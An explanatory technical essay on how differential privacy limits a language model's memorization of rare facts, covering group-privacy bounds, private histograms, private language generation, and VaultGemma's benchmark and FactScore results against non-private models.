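These results assume that subpopulations are independent, which is a heavy simplification for language. A language model is trained on millions of other pages, which provide evidence about which parts of a newsletter are likely to matter later. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their results to hold without the assumption. The proofs rely on an example mixing useful and useless information about its subpopulation, and on the algorithm being unable to separate the two.

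Their lower bound also covered only clusters with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to clusters with several examples. It measures excess memorization, the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the cluster itself.

In the basic task, the model must decide whether a new point belongs to a cluster or to the background, where both follow bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions. Two points from the same cluster are only weakly correlated, by roughly 1/√d in each dimension. To gain one useful bit about a future point, the model therefore needs on the order of d bits about a single training point. With n training points from the cluster, it needs only about d/n bits, so ten examples reduce the requirement roughly tenfold.

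Excess memorization falls at different rates in different tasks. When the points consist of yes-or-no features that all lean slightly towards the cluster's centre, it falls at about the same rate until n reaches roughly √d, and soon afterwards almost none is necessary. In the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, each additional example cuts excess memorization by a factor of about four. Feldman and colleagues describe simple algorithms that come close to these minimums, so the bounds are nearly exact.

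This suggests that a model can learn a rare fact, such as a birthday, from several independently written pages while keeping less of each page. Exact copies don't have this effect, since ten copies of the newsletter share all the same irrelevant details and count as one example in the theory.

### Why some groups lose more

If the accuracy lost by limiting memorization comes from rare cases, groups with more rare cases should lose more. Feldman illustrates this with a population in which five sixths of the data follows the first row of the table above and one sixth follows the second. With 60,000 training examples in total, the same limit reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. Even when two groups are the same size, a group with five times as many subpopulations loses about twice as much accuracy as the other.

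Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, observed such effects in experiments with DP-SGD at about the same time. In the clearest experiment, they cut the number of training images of the handwritten digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

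DP-SGD's clipping and noise did this damage only in combination. With either one alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and the network needed large gradients from them to learn the digit. Noise alone did little harm because those gradients were larger than the noise, but clipping shrank them until they no longer were. During private training, the average gradient for the 8s rose to 170 and was still 110 at the end, while the clipping limit was 1.

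The same paper includes an early language model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The private and non-private versions both had an overall accuracy of about 18%, but the private one used a smaller range of words and did worse for people with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. Common words account for most correct predictions, so losing rarer ones barely changed the overall score.

Later studies found mixed results. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one experiment in which DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an underrepresented one. But on Adult and Dutch, two datasets of personal records, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. The complexity of each group's data and the choice of model also seem to affect the loss.

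The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that the effect also occurs with PATE, a method in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels and the trainer adds noise to the vote. At similar privacy levels, though, PATE produces smaller disparities than DP-SGD. The survey also lists possible remedies, such as a separate clipping limit for each group.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how DP-SGD trains a small two-layer network. In its model, each example has a part shared by its whole class and a part peculiar to that example. The network can classify by the shared part, or it can memorize peculiarities that tend to go with the class. Clipping and noise weaken memorization more than they weaken learning of the shared part, and the bound on the error grows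 faster for examples that depend on memorization.

"Long-tailed" has an unusual meaning here, because it refers to atypical examples, which are not necessarily infrequent. An example belongs to the tail if its peculiar part closely matches what a network trained without privacy has memorized, however many similar examples there are. In the experiments on artificial data, for example, each of the five classes had 100 training examples.

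Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy was nearly the same on typical and atypical images without privacy, but clearly lower on atypical images with DP-SGD at ε = 8. These experiments support the theory better than the theorem alone does, because the theorem compares only upper limits on the two errors. However, the researchers had to use a substitute measure of atypicality for the real images, based on how much each image adds to the variation within its class.

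The result is only indirectly relevant to rare facts. "She was born on 14 March" is an ordinary sentence with rare content. A page in an unusual dialect may be atypical yet contain a fact found on thousands of other pages.

### From pictures to facts

Feldman's theory is about classifying pictures, but in one respect it fits birthdays better. A photograph almost never recurs pixel for pixel, so memorizing it helps only if the model treats similar photographs the same way. Feldman therefore adds an assumption about how strongly a model's answer for one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others, and not fitting an example adds less error as that link weakens. The assumption is provable for some simple classifiers and plausible for deep networks. A question about the bookkeeper's birthday does recur, so the simple version of the theorem, which treats every point separately, covers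 it directly, provided that the model recognises the question in different words.

The theorem also requires that the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label. Whether that holds for pictures depends partly on the method. A network that has learned more about birds in general might classify an odd photograph correctly without having memorized one like it, and a privacy limit would then reduce accuracy less. Better general learning doesn't help with an arbitrary fact like the bookkeeper's birthday.

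Memorizing a fact helps in fewer cases, however. A label learned from one unusual bird helps with every similar bird, whereas the birthday helps only when someone asks for it. Like the singleton-rate theorem, the formula for τ₁ assumes that users ask about things as often as the training data mentions them. Forgetting the date causes no errors if nobody asks about the bookkeeper, but it causes more errors than τ₁ suggests if the gardening club asks every spring. The 7 points in the Zipf example are therefore not an estimate for any actual chatbot.

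The two theories also differ in what counts as an error. Feldman's classifier must always choose a label, and any wrong label is an error, whereas "I don't know" is a valid response in the singleton-rate theorem. A model that doesn't memorize singleton facts will therefore give fewer correct answers, but not necessarily more false ones.

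## How many copies of a fact does differential privacy require?

A guarantee of ε = 2 prevents any model from reliably giving the bookkeeper's birthday if only one record states it, but does not prevent a model from learning Einstein's birthday, which thousands of records state. The definition of differential privacy determines roughly how many copies of a fact are needed to make it learnable. For many facts, a handful or about a dozen are enough.

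### From one record to k records

Suppose k records state the birthday. Let p_k be the probability that the trained model gives the correct date when all k records are in the data, and p_0 the probability when none of them is. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, derives a limit for such groups by changing one record at a time. Each change produces a pair of neighbouring datasets, so the definition applies at every step:

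p_1 ≤ e^ε × p_0 + δ

p_2 ≤ e^ε × p_1 + δ ≤ e^(2ε) × p_0 + δ(1 + e^ε)

After k steps, the terms multiplying δ form a geometric series, and the limit becomes

p_k ≤ e^(kε) × p_0 + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

By group privacy, each extra copy of a fact multiplies the ceiling by about e^ε, or 7.4 at ε = 2, for any differentially private training algorithm.

For VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna give ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where neighbouring datasets differ in whether one sequence is blanked out. With these values and p_0 = 1/365, the ceiling is 2% for one copy of the birthday, as worked out earlier, and 15% for two copies. For three copies the formula gives 110%, which sets no limit because it is above 100%.

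A weaker limit remains because the definition also covers the model failing to give the date. With two copies, the model must fail at least 85% of the time. A third copy can reduce this minimum failure rate by at most a factor of 7.4, to 11.5%, so the model can be right at most 88% of the time. With a fourth copy, the maximum rises to 98%, and for practical purposes the guarantee no longer restricts what the model can output about this birthday.

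A fact with more possible values needs more copies. Suppose several pages give the bookkeeper's nine-digit bank account number, and a model trained without them would guess it once in a billion attempts. A model trained with nine copies can be right at most 7% of the time, and one trained with ten at most 49%. A model therefore needs at least eleven copies to be right half the time.

If we ignore δ and ask when the ceiling reaches one half, we get a general rule for a fact with N equally likely values:

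k ≥ ln(N/2)/ε.

For the birthday, the right-hand side is 2.6, so three copies are necessary. For the account number, it is just over 10, so eleven copies are necessary. The requirement grows slowly with N, since a thousand times as many possible values adds only about 3.5 copies at ε = 2. It is much more sensitive to ε. At ε = 0.5, the birthday needs eleven copies and the account number needs 41.

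At ε = 8, which is within the range that Ponomareva and colleagues consider reasonable, differential privacy requires only one copy of the birthday. The guarantee would permit a model to learn the date from a single newsletter and state it more than 99.9% of the time. If a model trained at ε = 8 fails to do so, the cause is something other than the definition of privacy.

The rule holds even if the model favours some dates over others. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the general version, which theorists call a packing argument, in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*. A model that favours 1 January may need fewer copies to learn the birthdays of people born on that date. But its probabilities for the 365 dates add up to at most one, so at least one date has a probability of 1/365 or less. To learn that someone was born on that date, the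 model needs at least as many copies as the rule requires.

The value of p_0 also depends on the rest of the training data. If other pages reveal that the bookkeeper was born in March, p_0 rises to 1/31. The model can then give the correct date with a probability of up to 24% after training on one copy of the full date, and up to 90% after two. Facts that a model can partly infer from other data need fewer copies, so differential privacy reduces accuracy most on arbitrary facts.

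### How close an algorithm can come

An 88% ceiling doesn't guarantee that any algorithm gets near it, but a simple method does fairly well on a single question with a fixed list of answers. The exponential mechanism, which Vadhan credits to McSherry and Talwar, picks an answer at random, favoring those with more support. For the birthday question, it can give each date a weight of e^(ε × c), where c is the number of records that contain it. Adding a record multiplies one weight by e^ε and leaves the others unchanged, so no date's probability changes by more than that factor.

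With ε = 2 and no contradictory records, this program gives the right date 2% of the time with one copy, 13% with two, 53% with three and 89% with four. For the account number, it is right 33% of the time with ten copies and 78% with eleven. In both cases, its accuracy first exceeds 50% at exactly the number of copies the rule requires. If each record states only one person's birthday, the program can do the same for every person without using more of the privacy budget.

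The drawback is that it names a random date for anyone the data doesn't mention. A program that usually answers "I don't know" instead has a lower p_0, and therefore needs more copies. Suppose it abstains 99% of the time when it has no information and otherwise guesses evenly, so that p_0 is 1/36,500. With four copies, it can give the right date at most 8% of the time, and it needs at least five to exceed 50%. The number of extra copies needed grows only logarithmically as guesses become rarer.

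### Publishing all frequent facts

If a program never publishes anything that is absent from its data, then p_0 = 0 and only the δ term remains in the formula. If δ is also 0, the limit is zero for every k, so the program can never publish anything. Even a tiny δ makes publishing possible, as a method called the stability-based histogram shows.

The method addresses a leak that noise alone doesn't stop. Suppose a company publishes how many of its customers own each model of phone. Even if it adds noise to every count, a model that only one customer owns appears in the list only because of that customer. Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially private partition selection*, use this example to explain why the list of items needs protection as well as the numbers. For facts, the procedure is:

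1. Extract the fact that each record states, and count how many records state each one.
2. Add random noise to every count above zero. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a typical size of 1/ε, or half a record at ε = 2.
3. Publish the facts whose noisy counts reach a threshold, and drop the others.

The threshold has to be high enough to hide singletons. If the only record with a fact disappears, the fact can't be on the list, so the definition allows the program to publish a singleton with probability δ at most. Laplace noise exceeds ln(1/(2δ))/ε with probability exactly δ. The threshold is therefore

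1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε,

which comes to 12.1 for VaultGemma's ε and δ.

This constant applies when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record. In Vadhan's version, which also appears in *Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach* (2024), they differ by replacing one record with another. A replacement changes two counts, so each count gets half the privacy budget. The threshold becomes 1 + 2 ln(2/δ)/ε, or about 25 copies for the same ε and δ.

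In *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) trace the procedure to 2009 work by Korolova and colleagues on publishing search queries, where nobody can list all the possible items in advance. The threshold does not depend on the number of possible items. If a program added noise to every possible item, including those with a count of zero, some absent items would get large counts by chance, and the program would have to raise the threshold as the number of possible items grew. According to *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (2017), the histogram avoids this because it considers only items that occur, and there are at most as many of those as there are records.

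Desfontaines and colleagues also found the best possible method for the case in which each record contributes one item. The probability of publishing an item is zero at zero copies and rises with each further copy as far as differential privacy allows. Up to a certain count, this probability exactly equals the δ term in the group privacy formula, so the method reaches the limit. The table gives the ceilings for the two earlier examples and, in the last column, the probabilities this method attains, all at ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

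| Copies | Ceiling for a birthday | Ceiling for a nine-digit number | Best publication of a fact from an unlimited set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 15% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 3 | 88% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 4 | 98% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 93% | 6% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99% | 46% |
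| 13 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 93% |

The simple Laplace version is only slightly worse, at 39% with twelve copies and 91% with thirteen. Desfontaines and colleagues report that their improvement matters mainly when ε is small.

The last column is also an upper limit on the number of copies any fact needs. For a sixteen-digit card number at ε = 2, the rule without δ requires 19 copies, but the histogram can publish the number once there are 13, because p_0 is so small that the δ allowance outweighs it. Ignoring δ is safe for birthdays, but it overstates the number of copies needed for facts with far more than 1/δ possible values.

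So at ε = 2, a private program can publish, in a single release, nearly every fact that appears in thirteen or more records, without adding false ones of its own. It will also repeat an error that thirteen records share. It would almost certainly publish nothing about the bookkeeper's birthday, which appears in only one record.

### Several facts in one record

The calculation so far assumes that each record states one fact. A sequence of 1,024 tokens can easily state ten, in which case a single record affects ten counts. The simplest remedy is to split ε and δ into ten equal parts, one for each fact, which raises the Laplace threshold from 12 to about 124 copies. Alternatively, the program could pick one fact at random from each record and ignore the rest, but then ten copies of the page would add only one, on average, to the birthday's count.

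Gaussian noise works better because the number of copies required rises more slowly than the number of items per record. Desfontaines and colleagues recommend a weighted form for four or more items per record, which lets a record with few items give each of them more support. Other methods process the records in turn and shift a record's support away from items that have already passed the threshold. These methods usually publish the most items, but they are difficult to run on very large datasets because each decision depends on all the earlier ones.

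When a record can contribute more than one item, there is generally no exact answer like the one in the table. Harrison and Manurangsi prove that, for some privacy settings, no single method is best in this case, because a method that does better on one dataset must do worse on another. Their method replaces the Gaussian noise in existing algorithms so that they can publish more items at the same level of privacy, but it doesn't reveal how often each item occurs. Methods that add noise to the counts could publish those too, but they release fewer items under the variant of differential privacy that Harrison and Manurangsi study.

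### What this implies about DP-SGD

The histogram shows that the definition of privacy itself permits learning facts with a few dozen copies, but DP-SGD may still fail to learn them. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for VaultGemma, thirteen copies move the model at most about a quarter as far as the typical noise does over the whole run. It would take nearly fifty copies just to match the noise, even if all their gradients pointed the same way. Experiments on private fine-tuning provide measured thresholds.

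Part of the gap exists because DP-SGD is more general. The histogram gets its list of facts from a program built to recognize them, and it is published once. A model trained with DP-SGD has to learn grammar, style and everything else from the same noisy updates, and the privacy accounting covers an attacker who sees all 100,000 steps.

The comparison also makes the histogram look better than it is. The histogram needs an extraction program that can recognise that "born on 14 March" and "turns 70 this Pi Day" give the same date. The program must treat each record separately, because the privacy proof fails if one page can change what the program extracts from another. The result is a list of facts rather than a language model. The list could be used as training text or as a database for a model to consult, but neither would help with facts below the threshold.

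### Whose copies count

The number k counts privacy units, so the same text can supply very different numbers of copies under different guarantees. Suppose the gardening club's secretary mentions the bookkeeper's birthday in 500 newsletters, all from one account. If the unit is a sequence, k can be as high as 500, and at ε = 2 a model may learn the date. Under user-level privacy, removing the secretary's data removes every mention, so k = 1 and the 2% ceiling applies again.

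*Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the problem so that each user contributes a set of items, and an item counts once per user however often that user typed it. The histogram's threshold of about a dozen then refers to a dozen different people. This suits a keyboard company that wants to learn a new slang word without learning a password that one customer types often.

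VaultGemma's sequence-level unit can instead raise the count, because a document may appear up to seven times and each appearance counts separately. At seven copies, the ceiling for a birthday is above 99.9%, so the group guarantee gives it no meaningful protection. The ceiling for the nine-digit account number is still only about 0.12%. Most of the source datasets supply a document fewer than three times, so a birthday stated once on an otherwise unique page from one of them has a ceiling of at most 15%. If the page states the date in two distant paragraphs, each copy of the page may supply it in two sequences.

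### Generating valid text under privacy

A model that can't learn a rare fact may still write correct sentences. Theorists study the difference between learning and generating in a setting called language generation in the limit, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each reveal, the generator produces a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret language and has not yet been revealed.

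Identification, an older task, demands more than generation because the learner must eventually settle on the correct language and name it. Even without a privacy requirement, identification is impossible for most interesting collections of languages, whereas generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning any that can be written as a numbered list.

Mehrotra and colleagues add differential privacy with δ = 0. Changing one string in the input may alter the probability of any entire sequence of outputs by a factor of e^ε at most. They prove that private generation is still possible for every countable collection. Their algorithm checks the data only at steps 1, 64, 729 and so on through the sixth powers. At each check it does the following:

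- It counts, for a growing list of candidate languages, how many of the strings seen so far fall outside each candidate, and adds Laplace noise to the counts.
- It lowers the priority of candidates that miss too large a share of the strings.
- Starting from the highest priority, it takes the strings that the candidates have in common, and stops before the overlap becomes finite.
- It outputs a random string from that overlap.

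The true language contains every example, so noise eventually stops lowering its priority and it becomes one of the candidates in the overlap. From then on, every new string is valid. The algorithm can keep checking forever because the k-th check uses privacy budget proportional to 1/k², and these amounts add up to a finite total.

Privacy does increase the number of examples a generator needs. For some collections of m languages, one example is enough without privacy, but a private generator needs on the order of m/ε examples if the same number must suffice for every language and every order of presentation. The proof uses the packing argument again. The m languages can form almost 2^m different overlaps, each of which is the only right response to some input. Since ln(2^m) is proportional to m, the rule ln(N)/ε gives m/ε.

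Privacy restricts identification much more. Suppose the collection contains just two languages, one with all strings and one with only the strings of even length. Without privacy, the learner can guess "even" until a string of odd length appears and then switch for good. A private learner can't switch because of a single string. It has to wait for several odd-length strings, and the adversary can space them so far apart that the evidence is never strong enough to overturn the learner's earlier guess. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can identify the language in such cases, however large ε is. Yet generation from this pair is trivial, because a string of even length is valid in both languages.

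The impossibility depends on the adversary controlling the order of the strings. If the strings are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, odd strings turn up at a steady rate, so their number grows without limit. Identification is then possible with privacy for exactly the same collections as without it. As with facts, a private learner can absorb evidence however rare it is, provided it recurs enough times.

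Wang and Ye (2026), in *Private Uniform Language Generation*, determine when a fixed number of examples is enough for a whole collection. They allow a small δ and require the generator to succeed with probability one. Without privacy, a fixed number is enough exactly when the closure dimension is finite, meaning the largest number of examples that can leave only finitely many strings certain to be valid. With privacy, the nested branching dimension must also be finite.

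The second quantity, a dimension, is the largest number of times in a row that a generator can face a choice with no safe answer. Such a choice arises when an infinite set of strings contains several smaller infinite sets, any of which might be the full set of valid strings, and the smaller sets have only finitely many strings in common. The generator then can't keep producing new strings that belong to all of them, so it must commit to one.

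Like the histogram, their algorithm releases only what would survive the loss of a few records. It works out which strings would still be certain to be valid after dropping any one example, any two, any three and so on. It then looks for an infinite set of outputs that stays the same over a long stretch of this sequence. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the nested branching dimension, while the proven minimum grows so slowly that it is almost constant. The amount of data that privacy requires in this setting is therefore still far from settled.

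Generating valid strings is easier than recalling a fact because the generator can choose what to say. When the examples fit several languages, it can produce only strings that are valid in all of them, and losing one example seldom rules out every such string. A private learner asked for a birthday can't do this, because each of the 365 possible dates calls for a different answer. It has to identify the correct date or say "I don't know", which is the only answer that is acceptable in every case.

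The theorems also set a low standard for good text. A generator can meet it by producing endless valid strings from a small, safe part of the language, without covering the rest. For example, a chatbot that wrote flawless sentences about Paris but never mentioned a gardening club would meet this standard.

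## How much factual knowledge is lost when pretraining is private?

At VaultGemma's level of privacy, a program built to count facts could publish nearly every fact that appears in thirteen or more records. VaultGemma appears to have learned far less than that. It correctly answers about 11% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, answers about 40%. The two models also differ in ways unrelated to privacy, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much knowledge is lost to private training.

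### The training run

Google trained VaultGemma on the dataset it had built for Gemma 2, an earlier family of open models. The dataset is mostly English web pages, code and science articles. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. This comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the dataset. Google trained Gemma 3 1B on about 2 trillion tokens, so the private model processed roughly 26 times as much text.

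The hardware could not process such a batch at once. According to the VaultGemma technical report, each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before each update to the model. The VaultGemma team chose short sequences because they need less computation, which left more for large batches.

### Why private training favours small models and huge batches

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation in private training. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training computation. The private version depends on the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier σ divided by the number of examples in a batch. This ratio measures how much noise remains in each coordinate of the gradient after averaging over the batch.

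For VaultGemma the ratio is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 millionths of the clipping limit. But noise is added to each of about a billion coordinates, and its total length grows with the square root of their number, so the whole noise vector is about 0.04 times the clipping limit. The averaged gradient can't be longer than the limit, and is usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples partly cancel out. With the same σ and only 1,000 sequences per batch, the noise would be about 19 times the limit and would overwhelm the averaged gradient.

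Without privacy, one step with a large batch achieves roughly the same as many steps with small ones, up to a certain batch size. Private training loses this flexibility because every step adds fresh noise, which favors large batches. Large batches take more computation, however. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model ten times larger can train on only a tenth as many tokens. Private training usually gains more from using that computation for more examples than for more parameters.

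McKenna and colleagues measured the trade-off by training BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They kept the batch at 1,024 examples, tried 18 noise levels and then calculated which combinations of batch size and ε would produce each level. With 10²² operations of training, the best model had about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without it. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run typically used 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter (VaultGemma used about 53,000), while the usual rule for non-private training is 20.

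VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By the same rule, that would have been enough to train a model with around 50 billion parameters without privacy. Larger models know rarer facts, so using this computation for privacy loses factual knowledge, and a comparison of equally large models leaves out that loss.

How much computation is useful depends on the amount of data. At ε = 1 with 100,000 records, McKenna and colleagues estimate that extra computation stops helping at about 10¹⁶ operations, when the model's uncertainty about a hidden token is still equivalent to an even choice among about 1,450 tokens. With a billion records, they estimate that it helps until nearly 10²³ operations, when the uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about four tokens. With that much data, raising ε from 4 to 64 hardly reduces the error further.

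These figures describe average error, which depends mostly on common words and patterns. More data helps less with rare facts. With the same batch size and number of steps, doubling the number of sequences halves how often the model sees each one, so the extra data doesn't help the model learn a fact unless the new text repeats it.

Larger batches should help rare facts more. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that returns from larger batches start to diminish at around N√(ε/T) examples, where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. For VaultGemma this gives roughly 57 million sequences, about a hundred times its actual batch. With a batch ten times larger, each sequence would appear about 40 times in training instead of four. If that batch needed about the same σ, then by the rough arithmetic used earlier, about five copies of a fact would match the noise, instead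 of nearly fifty. The run would also have taken ten times as much computation, so limited computation may explain much of the gap between what the guarantee permits and what VaultGemma could learn.

The scaling laws also show that the noise makes learning harder even when ε is so large that the formal guarantee provides practically no protection. At ε = 1,000, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more as it does at ε = 1 than as it does in ordinary training.

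One weakness of the laws is their assumption that only the noise-batch ratio matters, not the batch size that produced it. In a separate test at higher noise levels, smaller batches unexpectedly led to lower error, and McKenna and colleagues could not fully explain why. For VaultGemma, the team chose learning rates more carefully when refitting the laws, and the final training error came within 1% of the prediction. Google can thus forecast a private model's average error well, but that forecast doesn't show which facts the model will know.

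### Benchmark scores

In the technical report, the VaultGemma team compares its model with Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. TriviaQA asks for a free answer, so guessing earns almost nothing. The other six tests offer a choice:

- ARC-C and ARC-E contain harder and easier school science questions.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description.
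- PIQA concerns practical tasks.
- SIQA concerns social situations.
- BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Random guessing scores 25% on average on a test with four options per question. The last column of the table therefore gives VaultGemma's shortfall as a share of Gemma 3's score, after subtracting the chance score from both models' scores.

| Test | Chance | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Loss above chance |
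|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 72% |
| ARC-C | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | 89% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 61% |
| ARC-E | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 42% |
| BoolQ | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 36% |
| PIQA | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 34% |
| SIQA | 33.3 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given | 20% |

The raw scores exaggerate how much more factual knowledge suffers than other abilities. VaultGemma's TriviaQA score is 72% lower than Gemma 3's, and no other score is more than 36% lower, but correcting for chance removes most of that contrast. The corrected loss is larger on ARC-C than on TriviaQA, and not much smaller on HellaSwag, which needs little encyclopedic knowledge.

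The 89% loss on ARC-C is imprecise. VaultGemma scored only 1.45 points above chance on about 1,170 questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the true loss could be as low as about 70%. On BoolQ, about 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would do as well as VaultGemma. ARC requires scientific facts as well as reasoning, so it is a poor contrast to a knowledge test. Despite what the raw scores suggest, the table supports only the modest conclusion that private pretraining severely weakened factual recall and weakened some other abilities about as much.

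Google describes VaultGemma as comparable with non-private models from about five years earlier. This is true only on average. VaultGemma answers nearly twice as many TriviaQA questions as GPT-2 but does clearly worse on HellaSwag. The training data probably explains some of this, since OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text and many TriviaQA answers are in Wikipedia. GPT-2's ARC-C score looks wrong because it is higher than Gemma 3's, even though GPT-2 is 20 points behind Gemma 3 on the easier questions from the same collection.

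The test settings are not entirely clear either. Google's model card lists VaultGemma's HellaSwag score with ten worked examples before each question, but the technical report gives the same score with no examples.

The trivia questions that Gemma 3 1B answers correctly and VaultGemma misses probably concern mostly fairly common facts. Gemma 3 1B is a small model trained without differential privacy, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the questions models answer correctly are mostly those with many supporting documents in the training data. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee allows a model to learn such facts. Facts that differential privacy puts out of reach, such as the bookkeeper's birthday, can explain little of the 28-point gap, because Gemma 3 1B would rarely answer questions about them correctly either.

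### How FactScore works

TriviaQA counts correct answers to short questions. It gives no credit for "I don't know", and it doesn't show how much of a longer text is false. Ramesh and colleagues measured this with FactScore, a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article, had it write the article, and then scored the text in four steps:

1. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits the text into separate claims that can each be true or false.
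2. A filter removes repetitive claims, which could otherwise inflate the score.
3. For each remaining claim, a search finds relevant passages in the real Wikipedia article.
4. Llama decides whether these passages support the claim.

The score is the share of claims that are supported. Suppose a model writes that GPTZero detects AI-written text, that Edward Tian developed it and that it launched in 2019. The first two claims are right, but GPTZero launched in January 2023, so the text scores 67%.

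FactScore counts only the claims a model makes, so leaving out a fact the model doesn't know doesn't lower its score. A lower score means that a larger share of the model's claims were unsupported. It doesn't measure how much the model knows, and a text with two safe claims can score higher than one with twenty informative claims and a few mistakes. A true claim also lowers the score if the reference article doesn't mention it.

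Llama's judgements are not very reliable. When people checked whether sources supported claims from another part of the study, their agreement with Llama was only 0.23 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for text from a privately trained model than for ordinary text. Small differences in FactScore should therefore be treated with caution, even when they are statistically significant.

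### What the models wrote

The test used three sets of article titles: 124 about AI, chosen mainly to cover products and models that did not exist before 2020; 231 from science articles created after 2020; and 250 from randomly chosen older articles. The table gives the average FactScore in percent. GPT-2 XL is the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the benchmark table, and Gemma 2B belongs to the first Gemma generation.

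| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 39.1 |
| Older Wikipedia | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 29.3 | 17.6 |

On all three sets, a larger share of VaultGemma's claims were unsupported than of any ordinary Gemma model's. On the older articles, at least a quarter of its texts contained no supported claims.

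In relative terms, VaultGemma's scores are 17–22% below Gemma 3's, a much smaller drop than the 72% on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that a model can often guess a good deal from a title. A model that has never read about "Vaccine storage" can still write several true sentences about it. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL before any of the science articles existed, so its scores on them give an idea of how far such guesses and general background go. Gemma 3 scores 11.3 points higher than GPT-2 XL on those articles, and VaultGemma only 0.4 points higher.

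Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL on science across all the texts, but GPT-2 XL was slightly ahead when they compared only the worst text for each title. This is the most worrying result for private pretraining, since VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles. It doesn't mean that VaultGemma learned no science, because many of the subjects, such as malaria therapy or the history of public health in Chicago, are older than their articles, and GPT-2 XL's training data could have covered them in other sources.

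On AI articles, VaultGemma scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-2 XL, which was trained before most of the products existed. On the older articles, its lead was 4.4 points. Private pretraining clearly taught VaultGemma some facts that recur across many pages.

### How much of the gap is due to privacy

The ideal comparison would be a model with the same architecture, data and number of training steps as VaultGemma, but trained without clipping or noise. No such model exists, and each available substitute differs in at least one important way.

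Gemma 3 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on newer data with a newer method. The difference in data is a particular problem for the AI set, which includes GPT-4.5. OpenAI released that model in February 2025, but VaultGemma's dataset dates from Gemma 2, a 2024 model, so VaultGemma could not have learned about GPT-4.5 under any privacy setting.

A comparison with Gemma 2 2B avoids that problem because it shares VaultGemma's data mixture, though it has about twice as many parameters. VaultGemma trails it by 6.2 points on AI articles, 10.8 on science and 6.7 on the older articles, so fresher data can't explain the whole gap.

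Size may matter even though Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B score within three points of each other on every set, because Gemma 3's better training may make up for its smaller size. A one-billion-parameter model with Gemma 2's data and method would probably score below both, in which case part of VaultGemma's deficit would be unrelated to privacy.

Google also trained both of these models by distillation, in which a small model learns from the predictions of a larger one. VaultGemma could not learn this way from an ordinary model trained on the same data, because the larger model's predictions could reveal individual records and break the privacy guarantee. Any knowledge VaultGemma lacks for this reason should therefore be counted as a loss caused by privacy.

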